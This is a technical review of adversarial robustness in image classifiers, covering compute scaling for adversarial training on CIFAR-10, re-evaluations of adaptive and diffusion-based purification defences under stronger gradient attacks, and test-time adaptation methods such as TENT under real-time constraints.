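Invalid images explain only a minority of the current errors. The other 1,902 images, 72% of the model's mistakes, remained recognisable, and the average person got about 83% of them right. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a geometric explanation for such mistakes. They started from random noise and generated images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, these images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while real photographs of one class varied in about ten by the same measure. If images the network classifies as "cat" fill nearly the whole space, some lie very close to any photograph of a dog.

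Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have fewer dimensions, but even the most robust remained far above the figure for real photographs. This is a correlation, and the 90% threshold is not equally strict for all networks. Robust networks are usually only 60–70% confident on test images they classify correctly, so the threshold selects unusually extreme images for them. If the explanation is right, more compute will help mainly to the extent that it removes the extra dimensions.

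### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

Debenedetti and colleagues concluded that scaling compute is neither effective nor efficient. Bartoldson and colleagues set a record by scaling it, although they agreed that scaling alone would not solve adversarial robustness. Differences in the data probably explain much of the difference in results. Debenedetti and colleagues never used more than about a million distinct synthetic images, so their longer runs mostly repeated the same images. Wang and colleagues showed that the number of distinct images can change robust accuracy by many points at the same training compute.

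The two curves also describe different things. Debenedetti and colleagues took the best result in each bin from a grid of existing settings, so their curve shows what those recipes achieved. The most influential setting, adding synthetic images, was available at every level of compute and did not count towards the compute total. Low-compute runs could therefore get most of the benefit, leaving less room for improvement at higher compute. The curve of Bartoldson and colleagues shows what a developer can achieve by choosing the best network size and amount of data at each level of compute.

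| | Debenedetti and colleagues | Bartoldson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images | None or 1 million | 5 million to 300 million |
| Compute of the largest run | about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs | about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs |
| Best AutoAttack accuracy | 60.14% | 73.71% |
| Gain from ten times the compute | about 1.4 points, starting from 60% | about 2.5 points, starting from 72% |
| Long-run behaviour of the formula | Accuracy grows without limit | Accuracy levels off |

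With better use of data, extra compute added almost twice as many points, even though the models were already more accurate. But 2.5 points is still a small gain for ten times the compute, so the two teams agree more than their headline results suggest.

### What the curves cannot tell a developer

Bartoldson and colleagues trained every model with ten attack steps (*K* = 10), so their formula has no term for *K*. Debenedetti and colleagues varied *K*, but their fitted curve combines it with every other source of compute. The best way to divide compute among network size, data and attack steps therefore remains unmeasured.

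A rough calculation can fill part of this gap. Fewer attack steps leave more compute for a larger network and more data, and the fitted curve gives the value of that compute at the level of the record model. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* measured how *K* itself changed robust accuracy when training used extra unlabelled images. The table combines the two, in percentage points relative to *K* = 10:

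| *K* | Compute left for size and data | Effect of that compute | Effect of *K* itself | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.80 times | +0.7 | −2.9 | −2.2 |
| 8 | 1.17 times | +0.2 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| 16 | 0.69 times | −0.4 | +0.5 | about 0 |

On these numbers, 10 steps is a reasonable choice, 16 would do about as well, and 4 would be too few. The effects of *K* were measured on models with about 58% robust accuracy and could differ at 74%. An experiment that varied *K* along with *N* and *D* would show whether they do.

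The fit by Bartoldson and colleagues also excluded networks with fewer than 100 million parameters trained on more than 10 million good images, because these did worse than the formula predicted. Their efficient 79-million-parameter model falls within the excluded region, but its measured accuracy of 71.59% shows that the recommendation worked there. Including the excluded runs barely changed the constants. But the formula probably overstates how well much smaller networks would do with very large datasets.

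Both studies used only WideResNets and CIFAR-10. A different type of network could have different constants, including a different floor.

### Results since 2024

The 366-million-parameter model from 2024 still led the CIFAR-10 leaderboard in April 2026. RobustBench places MeanSparse second because an attack designed for it lowers its score from 75.28% to 73.10%. The leaderboard has few recent entries, and the models Bunzel counted in July 2026 all date from 2018 to 2024.

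Wu, Song and colleagues reported a higher result, which is not on the leaderboard, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They replaced the WideResNet with a vision transformer (ViT), which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate to one another. Their largest model reached 74.97% under AutoAttack, though one table in the paper gives 74.94%. They used ten-step TRADES and the 50 million synthetic images that Wang and colleagues had released.

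The table compares the training compute of these models, estimated at 27 forward passes per sample. The estimates assume that an epoch is 50,000 images, as it was for Wang and colleagues. The larger transformer's compute is estimated from its parameter count.

| Model | Source | Samples | Training FLOPs | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | Wang and colleagues | 120 million | 3.4 × 10¹⁹ | 67.31% |
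| ViT-B/2 | Wu and colleagues | 100 million | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 71.31% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | Wang and colleagues | 100 million | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 70.69% |
| WideResNet-82-8 | Bartoldson and colleagues | about 340 million | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 71.59% |
| ViT-B/2 | Wu and colleagues | 300 million | 3.5 × 10²⁰ | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | Wu and colleagues | 100 million | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 72.17% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 500 million | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 73.71% |
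| ViT-L/2 | Wu and colleagues | 500 million | 2.1 × 10²¹ | 74.97% |

Wu and colleagues stress that their best model beat the WideResNet record with fewer parameters, fewer distinct images and lower-quality images. It also used about 50% more compute, because a transformer of this kind does more operations per parameter. Based on Bartoldson and colleagues' curve, that much extra compute would have added about 0.4 points to the WideResNet, or a third of the transformer's lead. The choice of optimiser explains little of the lead, since a WideResNet-28-10's accuracy rose only from 67.31% to 67.42% when Wu and colleagues trained it with the optimiser they used for their transformers.

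The transformers also gained more from longer training than from a larger network. Starting from the ViT-B/2 trained on 100 million samples, tripling the training length added 1.2 points, while switching to the larger ViT-L/2 took more compute and added 0.9. This suggests that the smaller transformer, like the earlier WideResNets, had too little training for its size. Using the larger network and training it five times as long added 3.7 points for about 18 times the compute, or just under three points for each tenfold increase, which is close to the rate for WideResNets. Changing the architecture slightly improved robustness at a given compute budget but did not much increase the gain from additional compute.

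Scaling has produced larger gains on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) describes a very large vision transformer, trained on more than a billion images, that beat the previous AutoAttack record by 11.4 points. This does not contradict the slow growth in the CIFAR-10 studies, which increased data by far less, but their exponents may not hold for other datasets. For language models used as classifiers, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the share of pretraining compute needed to reach a fixed level of robustness falls as models grow.

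## Adaptation steps as a defence against attacks

An adaptive defence runs an optimisation loop during every prediction to try to undo an attacker's changes to the input. Later tests found these defences much less robust than the original papers reported, partly because attacking through the loop takes so much computation that the first evaluations used shortcuts.

### One purification loop, step by step

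Adaptation steps can change the input (purification) or the model (model adaptation). Closed-loop control, by Chen, Li and Zhang, adapts the model by adding small corrections to each layer's output to bring the network's internal signals back towards a learned pattern.

SOAP, by Shi, Holtz and Mishne, is a purification defence. It assumes that a model should give similar predictions for two slightly altered copies of the same image, and that an attack disturbs this agreement. For each input *x* it does the following:

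1. Make two altered copies, *a*₁(*x*) and *a*₂(*x*), and run both through the model *f*.
2. Measure how far the predictions disagree: ‖*f*(*a*₁(*x*)) − *f*(*a*₂(*x*))‖.
3. Compute the gradient of this disagreement for every pixel, move the pixels to reduce it, and clip the result to a purification limit.
4. Repeat until the image has taken five steps.
5. Do all of this for eleven different purification limits, and keep the image with the lowest disagreement.
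6. Classify that image.

This takes 5 × 11 × 2 = 110 forward-backward passes, plus a final forward pass. If a forward-backward pass that computes only pixel gradients takes as much compute as two forward passes, one prediction takes about 221 times as much compute as with the static model. Croce and colleagues measured a running time 518 times as long. The number of steps is only a rough guide to running time, which also depends on the code and hardware. Closed-loop control needs five forward and four backward passes, but took 59 times as long as its static model.

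An attacker who takes the loop into account has to run it again at every attack iteration. If one prediction costs *P*, the attack has *T* iterations, each iteration averages over *M* runs of the defence, and computing a gradient costs *r* times as much as predicting, then:

$$\text{attack cost per image} \;\approx\; T \cdot M \cdot r \cdot P$$

Adding adaptation steps raises *P*, which increases the attacker's compute and the defender's compute by the same factor. Croce and colleagues attacked SOAP for 1,000 iterations, which took at least 110,000 forward-backward passes per image, or 25 times as many as AutoAttack makes on an image that withstands all four of its attacks.

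### Nine defences tested again

Croce and colleagues tested nine adaptive defences on CIFAR-10. The perturbation limit was 8/255, except for closed-loop control, where it was 2/255. The last column gives the robust accuracy of the same model without the defence.

| Defence (first author) | Changes | Adaptation steps | Prediction time | Reported | Re-evaluated | Static model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
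| SODEF (Kang) | Model | Set by a numerical solver | 2× | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Closed-loop control (Chen) | Model | 5 | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| HD (Wu) | Input | 20 | 46× | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Anti-adversary (Alfarra) | Input | 2 | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| SOAP (Shi) | Input | 5, for each of 11 limits | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| ATLD+ (Qian) | Input | 1 | 4× | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
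| AID-purifier (Hwang) | Input | 10 | 40× | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Contrastive purification (Mao) | Input | 40 | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| ADP (Yoon) | Input | 10, on each of 10 noisy copies | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

The 34.5% for closed-loop control is what Croce and colleagues got when they reproduced the original test. The original paper had reported 50%.

Five of the defences started from a static model that was already robust, and none improved on it. Four of these scored 1.0 to 5.5 points lower than the static model. With about 1,000 test images, gaps of one or two points could be due to chance, so only AID-purifier clearly made its model less robust. The remaining four defences started from models with little or no robustness. ADP gained the most, but its 33.7% is well below what ordinary adversarial training achieves, and each prediction takes 176 times as long.

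Some scores were inflated by how the attack was run, not by too little computation. The SODEF evaluation attacked the static model with AutoAttack and then tested the full defence on the images it returned. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails to find an adversarial example, so most of these images were clean. SODEF scored 60.9% on the full set. When Croce and colleagues instead kept the most harmful attempt for every image, the score fell to 52.2%.

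The anti-adversary defence could not have worked, because it moves the image to make the model more confident in the answer it already prefers, and this almost never changes the answer. The extra confidence only flattens the loss that gradient attacks rely on. Under an attack that uses only the predicted label, accuracy was 66.6% both with and without the defence.

Croce and colleagues tested Mao's defence with batches of 50 images so that the test would fit on one GPU. The original batches of 512 need several. They acknowledge that this may have hurt the defence, which compares each image with others in the same batch. Attacks made on the static model gave nearly the same scores as in the original paper (63.9% against 63.8%), so the smaller batch probably made little difference, but confirming this would take a full attack with batches of 512.

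### Why long loops defeat standard attacks

PGD needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the original pixels. The chain rule multiplies in one factor for each adaptation step between those pixels and the classifier. If each factor shrinks the gradient by 10%, 1.5% of it remains after 40 steps; if each enlarges it by 10%, the gradient grows 45-fold. Some operations, such as taking the sign of a gradient, have a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so no gradient passes back through them. Ordinary backpropagation also stores every intermediate state, so memory use grows with the number of steps.

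The way around this that takes the least compute is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the loop forwards as usual, but computes the gradient as though the loop had returned its input unchanged. This works when purification changes the image only slightly. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that blurring and JPEG compression change images little enough for BPDA to work, while purifiers built on image generators alter even clean images too much. For SOAP, Croce and colleagues used a better approximation, averaging the classifier's gradients over the intermediate images that the loop produces.

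If a defence adds noise, the gradient from one run reflects only one draw of that noise. Expectation over transformation (EoT) averages the gradient over *M* runs, which multiplies the compute by *M*. Against ADP, Croce and colleagues used only 10 attack iterations but averaged the gradient over 200 runs in each, for a total of 2,000 runs. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) used 200 iterations of 20 runs each and got almost the same score, 33.5%.

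An attacker can compute the exact gradient with less memory by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, store only the image and the noise at each step, then recompute that step when the backward pass reaches it. This keeps GPU memory constant as the number of steps grows, but doubles the running time. On the same GPU, ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory after 150 steps.

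### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise in many small steps. DiffPure, published by Nie and colleagues in 2022, uses one to purify inputs before they reach the classifier. It adds enough random noise to mask the attacker's changes, and the diffusion model then removes the noise, typically in 100 steps. The classifier needs no adversarial training. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) says the original paper reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, about four points above the 66.56% scored by the best adversarially trained model in Lee and Kim's comparison.

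Nie and colleagues had computed gradients by the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation backwards through the denoising process. Its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. Lee and Kim replaced it with a shorter surrogate loop that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, since 40 GB of GPU memory allowed exact gradients through only 20. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, went back to the full loop and computed exact gradients by recomputation. They report these scores for DiffPure:

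| Gradient through the purifier | Attack iterations × runs averaged | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (BPDA) | – | 81.40% |
| Adjoint method | – | 71.29% |
| Surrogate loop | 200 × 20 | 51.13% |
| Exact | 200 × 20 | 45.83% |
| Exact | 200 × 40 | 45.64% |
| Exact | 400 × 20 | 46.16% |

Better gradients lowered the score by more than 35 points, while doubling the iterations or the runs made no difference. The exact attack still takes 200 × 20 × 100 = 400,000 denoising steps per image, excluding backward passes. Li and colleagues used 512 test images, and Du and colleagues used 510. With a smaller classifier, Du and colleagues measured 42.75% after 100 attack iterations. An attack took 18 minutes per image, and one experiment took nine days on a workstation with three GPUs.

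AutoAttack is a poor choice here, although it is the standard for static models. Lee and Kim found that DiffPure's accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack but 46.84% under PGD with averaging.

Other purifiers lost even more. The robust accuracy of GDMP, which steers the denoising towards the original input, fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06% in Lee and Kim's test. Without the steering it was 38.44%, so the steering made GDMP easier to attack. Du and colleagues also attacked a defence that takes 1,500 small steps guided by an energy-based model, another kind of generative model. Its robust accuracy dropped from a reported 54.90% to 6.08%. They first retrained the energy-based model with smoother activation functions, because the original ones give second derivatives of zero and stop the gradient. With the retrained model, robust accuracy under BPDA was still 49.8%, so nearly all of the drop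 came from the better gradient rather than the retraining.

Randomness also means that measured robust accuracy is no longer strictly an upper bound, because a random defence may misclassify an image on one unlucky draw of noise but classify it correctly on most others. An evaluator who stops at the first mistake then overstates the attack's success. Du and colleagues took adversarial images made with the method from *DiffAttack* (2023) and classified each by averaging over 50 purifications. Robust accuracy rose from the reported 46.88% to 61.57%. In three repeated trials on 60 images, using 50 purifications instead of one reduced the standard deviation from 5.4 points to 1.7.

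### What the extra denoising steps buy

More denoising steps do not reliably make a purifier more robust. Li and colleagues varied their number while keeping the amount of added noise fixed:

| Denoising steps | Robust, fresh noise at each step | Robust, no fresh noise | Clean, fresh noise at each step | Clean, no fresh noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 41.4% | 17.6% | 91.8% |
| 5 | 31.3% | 42.2% | 68.8% | 92.4% |
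| 10 | 41.0% | 41.0% | 84.8% | 92.2% |
| 100 | 45.8% | 41.2% | 90.5% | 93.5% |

A single step without fresh noise is as robust as 100 and needs a hundredth of the denoising computation, but with fresh noise, 100 steps add about four points of robustness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) attributes most of the protection to the attacker not knowing the noise in advance. In its experiments, the purifiers remove little of the adversarial change when the attacker is given the exact random draws.

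The amount of added noise matters more than the number of steps used to remove it. Too little noise leaves the attack intact and too much destroys the image, so robustness peaks at a moderate level, as *DiffAttack* and Lee and Kim both found.

Purification does not combine well with adversarial training either. When Lee and Kim put a diffusion purifier in front of an adversarially trained model, its robust accuracy fell from 69.03% to 58.24%. With twice as many noising steps, it fell to 52.97%. This agrees with what Croce and colleagues found for the five robust static models.

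Purifiers do have the advantage of being less tied to a particular kind of attack. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a diffusion model to remove adversarial changes and compared it with a static model, the adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16 of Wang and colleagues. When each pixel value could change by at most 8/255, the usual limit, the purifier scored 47.7% and the static model 70.7%. When they limited the total squared change to the image instead, the purifier scored 63.3% and the static model, which had never trained on this kind of attack, scored 29.0%.

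### Defences and tests from 2026

The newest purifiers score much higher. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) denoises the image at two or three noise levels at each adaptation step, combines the results into a target and moves the image towards it. The two-level version scored 88.27% under a 20-iteration attack that approximates the gradient through the loop with a single step. Under AutoAttack, run through the whole loop on 128 images, the score was 71.09%. A variant with a learned model of adversarial changes scored 87.50%, about 12 points above the best static model on RobustBench.

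That last figure needs an independent test before anyone relies on it. The sample of 128 images gives a standard error of three points, and Lee and Kim had found AutoAttack weak against random purifiers. Score-Opt, an older defence of this type, kept 74.22% accuracy in the same AutoAttack test. Li and colleagues measured only 13.28% with exact gradients and 200 iterations, on what appears to be the same method with a larger classifier. AutoAttack could overstate the new defence's robustness by as much.

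Attack length still matters in some recent tests. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) evaluates purifiers on web-shop pages, using attacks that take gradients through every denoising step. Continuing the attack to 180 iterations and adding a restart lowered one purifier's accuracy by a further 15 points and another's by 2.5. The test used only 20 pages, so the true size of the 15-point drop could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5 to 30 points.

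Many evaluators still use attacks that need less compute. *NADD* (2026) tests a new diffusion defence with Lee and Kim's surrogate loop, citing the compute needed for full gradients, and *PurSAMERE* (2026) uses BPDA with 20 and 200 iterations. In audio, *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) leaves one competing defence out of its adaptive test because that defence runs three diffusion passes per evaluation, and assumes the defence would behave like DiffPure. Attacking even a short loop can take a lot of compute. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a successful attack on a purifier with nine diffusion steps occupied two A100 GPUs for two days.

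### Does a costly attack protect the defender?

Croce and colleagues suggested that slow predictions might become a strength if the defender's extra computation forced even more on the attacker. Yeh, Yu and Lu (2025), in *Test-Time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost*, built a defence for this purpose. It purifies each image along two diffusion paths, the second starting from a recoloured copy, so an attacker has to compute gradients for both. They timed it against DiffPure on four images:

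| Defence | Purification | Attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 35 s | 2,509 s | 71 |
| Two paths | 73 ± 34 s | 7,517 ± 1,970 s | 103 |

The attack times seem to cover a single iteration averaged over 20 runs. The second path doubled the defender's time and tripled the attacker's, but this may not be a real gain, because the purification time varied by almost half its mean. Yeh and colleagues' own analysis predicts that a second path doubles the compute for both sides and leaves the ratio unchanged, as does the formula above, where *P* cancels out. Randomness raises the ratio with the least extra compute for the defender, adding almost none while forcing the attacker to average over *M* runs.

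The second path did not clearly improve robustness. Under BPDA with averaging, the two-path defence scored 81.25% and DiffPure scored 80.92%, although the two-path defence took nearly 12 times as long to attack. Under PGD with averaging, they scored 53.12% and 46.88%, and the two-path defence took about six times as long to attack. These two scores are multiples of 1/32, so the sample may have been as small as 32 images, in which case the scores differ by two images. The two-path defence also scored 93.75% under the attack from *DiffAttack*, but Yeh and colleagues point out that this attack targets only one path. They also acknowledge that their approximate gradients may overstate robustness.

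The defender also has to run the adaptation steps on every input, while the attacker runs them only for the images attacked. An attack with 20 runs of 200 iterations computes 4,000 gradients. If each gradient takes three times as much compute as a prediction (a forward pass, its recomputation and a backward pass), the attack uses as much compute as 12,000 predictions. Doubling the length of the adaptation loop then adds the compute of one original prediction to every input and of 12,000 to every attack, so the defender's total compute rises by more than the attacker's unless more than one input in 12,000 is an attack. The extra compute could be justified where a single successful attack does great damage, but hardly for ordinary image classification.

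The attacker also doesn't need to run the exact attack to do most of the damage. In Du and colleagues' tests on DiffPure, the surrogate attack took about 4 minutes per image and left 50.6% accuracy, while the exact attack took 18 minutes and left 41.8%. Researchers define robust accuracy without any limit on the attacker's computation. If a defence only makes harmful changes slower to find, researchers can claim that it protects against attackers with a stated compute budget, but Yeh and colleagues do not state one.

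## Adaptation to natural changes under time limits

Test-time adaptation to natural changes such as blur, noise and bad weather involves no attacker, and robustness means average accuracy on the changed images. Adapting in time is difficult because a camera keeps producing images while the model is still adapting to earlier ones. Most published scores, however, come from tests that hold back the next images until the model has finished adapting.

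### Adapting to one batch with TENT

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, introduced the method on which many later ones build. TENT minimises the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of their uncertainty:

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

Here *p*꜀ is the probability the model gives to class *c*. A prediction of 70%, 20% and 10% for three classes has an entropy of 0.80, and one of 90%, 5% and 5% has 0.39. Lowering entropy needs no labels, because it only makes the model more confident. This can help because confident predictions are right more often, even on corrupted images.

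For each batch, TENT does the following:

1. Run the images through the network, recomputing the batch normalisation statistics (the mean and spread) from the current batch.
2. Output the predictions.
3. Compute the gradient of the average entropy and take one step on the scale and shift that each normalisation layer applies to its signals. These make up less than 1% of the model's weights.

The step comes after the prediction, so each batch benefits only from steps on earlier batches.

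The amount of adaptation depends on the number of steps per batch, the batch size and the number of batches processed so far. By default, TENT takes one step per batch of 64 images on ImageNet, so 50,000 images give about 780 steps.

Recomputing the mean and spread needs no backward pass and takes almost no extra time. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) measured its effect alone on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 types of corruption at five severities to the CIFAR-10 test images. Averaged over all 75 conditions, recomputing the statistics raised accuracy by 12.17 points, and full TENT raised it by 13.29. Recomputing the statistics therefore provided 92% of TENT's gain, although TENT took only 50 steps per condition in this test.

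Adaptation can also lower accuracy. Each method that Guha Majumdar and Saha tested was less accurate than the static model in six or seven of the 75 conditions. These were mostly mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, where the static model was already at least 90% accurate.

### When the data stream does not wait

Alfarra, Itani and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints*, designed a test in which batches arrive at a constant rate, just slow enough for the static model to keep up. A method that takes *k* times as long as the static model can adapt only to every *k*-th batch, with *k* rounded up to a whole number. The most recently adapted version of the model classifies the batches in between.

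The value of *k* was 1 for AdaBN, which only recomputes the normalisation statistics, and 3 for TENT. It was 54 for MEMO, which adapts to each image using several altered copies of it, and 810 for DDA, which redraws each image with a diffusion model. Since each corruption has about 780 batches, DDA would still be processing the first batch when the last one arrived.

These are the error rates for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, the ImageNet version of the corruption benchmark, at the highest severity:

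| Method | Error if the stream waits | Error at constant speed | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| EATA | 52.0% | 55.6% | 1st to 1st |
| SAR | 56.2% | 63.4% | 2nd to 4th |
| TENT | 57.3% | 61.6% | 3rd to 3rd |
| SHOT | 59.9% | 59.1% | 4th to 2nd |
| DDA | 64.4% | 82.0% | 5th to 7th |
| AdaBN | 68.5% | 68.5% | 6th to 5th |
| MEMO | 76.3% | 81.9% | 7th to 6th |
| Static model | 82.0% | 82.0% | – |

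SAR extends TENT by leaving out images with unreliable gradients and adding a second forward and backward pass to each step. The timings in Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026), in *Tempora*, help to explain its fall. On their GPU, TENT took 2.4 times as long as the static model and SAR took 4.9 times as long. Rounded up, this lets TENT adapt to every third batch, about 260 in all, and SAR to every fifth, about 156. SAR's lead of 1.1 points over TENT then becomes a deficit of 1.8. (The text of Alfarra and colleagues also puts SAR behind BN, a method similar to AdaBN, but their table shows SAR ahead, with 63.4% error against 66.7%.)

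SHOT, which fine-tunes most of the network, did slightly better when it skipped batches, perhaps because adapting to every batch was too much. On ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, SHOT's error was 70.3% when it adapted to every batch and 62.6% when data arrived at a constant speed and it skipped some. The static model's error was 63.8%.

MEMO and DDA carry nothing over from one image to the next, so they gain nothing on the batches they skip. MEMO lowers the error by 5.7 points on the images it adapts to, but it adapts to only one in 54. Its average gain should therefore be about 0.1 points, which is what Alfarra and colleagues measured.

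SAR regains its lead over TENT when the stream is slow enough. If batches arrive at a quarter of the original speed, the same timings imply that TENT can adapt to all of them but SAR only to every second one. At an eighth of the speed, both can adapt to every batch, so SAR should lead again. In the experiments, TENT had the lower error at a quarter of the speed and SAR at an eighth.

A slow method can also stay ahead if it starts with a large enough lead. On a vision transformer, the time limit raised SAR's error from 43.8% to 54.5% and TENT's from 55.0% to 61.1%.

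The default learning rates may exaggerate the effect of the time limit, because a method that takes fewer steps may need larger steps. On four types of corruption, raising TENT's learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.0004 lowered its error at constant speed from 60.8% to 55.9%, slightly below the 56.4% it reached at the lower rate with no time limit. The highest rate tested gave the lowest error, so an even higher one might have helped more.

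### Deadlines in milliseconds

Sreeram and colleagues criticise several features of this test. It ties the speed of the stream to the speed of the model, so it cannot represent a fixed requirement such as a camera's frame rate. It assumes that a second copy of the model can classify the skipped batches without using extra resources. Rounding *k* up also hides differences in speed. If batches arrive every 100 milliseconds, a method that takes 101 milliseconds and one that takes 200 both miss every second batch. A method that finishes just after a batch arrives also has to wait for the next one.

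Their replacement keeps the newest batch in memory until another arrives. At the static model's full speed, this lets TENT process 41% of the batches instead of a third. They propose three measures for different situations:

- Discrete utility is for hard deadlines. Batches arrive at fixed intervals, and a missed batch scores zero.
- Continuous utility is for a user who sends the next batch as soon as the last answer arrives. A correct answer loses value as the delay grows.
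- Amortised utility is for a limited total amount of extra time, such as a drone's battery might allow. Once the method has used it up, the model stops adapting and continues with its current weights.

Discrete utility is the share of batches processed, α, multiplied by the accuracy on those batches. If the static model processes every batch with accuracy *a*₀, an adaptive method does better only if:

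$$a_{\text{processed}} \;>\; \frac{a_0}{\alpha}$$

A method that processes half the batches must therefore double the static model's accuracy to break even. That is easy on images with impulse noise, where the static model is 2.6% accurate and the method needs 5.3%, but impossible on images with altered brightness, where the static model is 59.1% accurate and the method would need 118%. Whether adaptation is worth the delay thus depends heavily on how accurate the static model is.

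The table gives average scores on ImageNet-C under the strictest version of each measure. ETA is EATA without the term that discourages forgetting, SHOT-IM is a variant of SHOT, and CMF is a method from 2024.

| Method | Time per batch | No time limit | A batch every 39.9 ms | Value halves at 50 ms | 1 s of extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static model | 38.7 ms | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
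| AdaBN | 41.1 ms | 31.7% | 30.8% | 28.4% | 31.7% |
| TENT | 97.1 ms | 42.9% | 16.6% | 6.5% | 0.8% |
| ETA | 97.7 ms | 48.4% | 18.7% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| SHOT-IM | 121.0 ms | 42.4% | 13.5% | 4.7% | 32.2% |
| CMF | 160.1 ms | 49.1% | 11.5% | 3.8% | 0.5% |
| SAR | 195.2 ms | 44.1% | 7.8% | 2.7% | 0.4% |

With hard deadlines, TENT scores 14 points below AdaBN, although it beat AdaBN by seven points in the earlier test by Alfarra and colleagues. Both tests used the same dataset, type of network and batch size. The main difference is that skipped batches score zero under hard deadlines, whereas the earlier test sent them to a second copy of the model. A developer who can run that second copy should expect results closer to those of the earlier test.

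The response-time scores depend on the user never pausing between batches. TENT outputs its predictions after 41 milliseconds, then takes another 56 to update. A user who sends the next batch immediately has to wait for both the update and the new predictions, which leaves each correct answer with 15% of its value. If the user paused for 60 milliseconds, the update would finish before the next batch arrived, and each correct answer would keep about 89%.

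The scores near zero in the last column arose because most of the methods used up their second of extra time after about 20 batches and stopped adapting. The frozen models then relied on normalisation statistics gathered from too few batches, so their accuracy fell to 0.1%, the level of random guessing among 1,000 classes. SHOT-IM avoided this by keeping the statistics from training. The other methods could probably avoid it too by recomputing the statistics for each batch, which adds only about a millisecond.

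Sreeram and colleagues tested methods on 15 types of corruption under each of 16 time limits, for 240 timed tests. CMF was the most accurate method on ten of the 15 corruptions without a time limit, but another method beat it in 211 of the timed tests, and it was less accurate than the static model in 79. ETA was never the most accurate method without a time limit, but it was the most accurate in 103 of the timed tests.

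The count of 211 depends on which time limits the researchers chose. The correlation between the untimed and timed rankings was −0.19 when batches arrived every 39.9 milliseconds and 0.97 when they arrived every 159.6 milliseconds, so untimed results are a good guide if the stream is slow enough. But allowing more time per batch reduces capacity. In an example from Sreeram and colleagues, a system that could serve 53 cameras at full speed serves only 13 when each batch gets four times as long. They used default settings and a single random seed, so tuning could change some of the rankings.

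A simple schedule might avoid many of the missed deadlines. If batches arrive every 79.8 milliseconds, TENT is too slow to adapt to each one. Adapting to every second batch and only classifying the others would take about 138 milliseconds per pair of batches, within the 160 available, so no batch would be lost. Sreeram and colleagues call for methods that limit their own delay in this way, but the methods they tested use a fixed procedure for every batch.

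### Does leaving out images save time?

EATA, introduced in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2022), adapts only to images whose predictions are fairly confident and differ from those of images it has already used. The paper presents this as a way to save backward passes, and also reports that adapting to very uncertain images lowers accuracy.

Leaving out images saved ETA no time compared with TENT. ETA took 97.7 milliseconds per batch and TENT took 97.1. In the constant-speed test, EATA led TENT by 6.0 points, but it had already led by 5.3 when the stream waited for each method to finish adapting. Most of EATA's advantage therefore came from choosing better images to learn from.

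The filter can also reject too many images. Guha Majumdar and Saha found that their version of EATA differed from recomputing the statistics alone by only 0.09 points on average. The likely cause is the filter's threshold. The filter rejects an image if the cosine similarity between its predicted probabilities and the running average of earlier ones is above 0.05. If that average is spread evenly over ten classes, even a completely confident prediction has a similarity of 0.32 (1/√10), so the filter would reject nearly everything. With 1,000 classes, the similarity is 0.03, so confident predictions can pass. The small difference they found is probably due to a threshold that does not suit CIFAR-10 rather than a weakness of EATA itself.

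### When more steps stop helping

Entropy minimisation tends to raise accuracy at first and then lower it. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) traced this to the network's internal representations of images. The first steps move the representations of test images close to those of training images, but after many steps the two are far apart. Entropy can keep falling throughout, because a model can become more confident while becoming less accurate.

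The point at which adaptation starts to raise the error depends on the task. When Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues used TENT to adapt a model trained on house numbers to the handwritten digits of MNIST, one pass over the test data lowered the error from 18.2% to 10.0%, and ten passes lowered it to 8.2%. Adapting from handwritten digits to house numbers raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%, perhaps because a model that starts out mostly wrong can become more confident in its mistakes.

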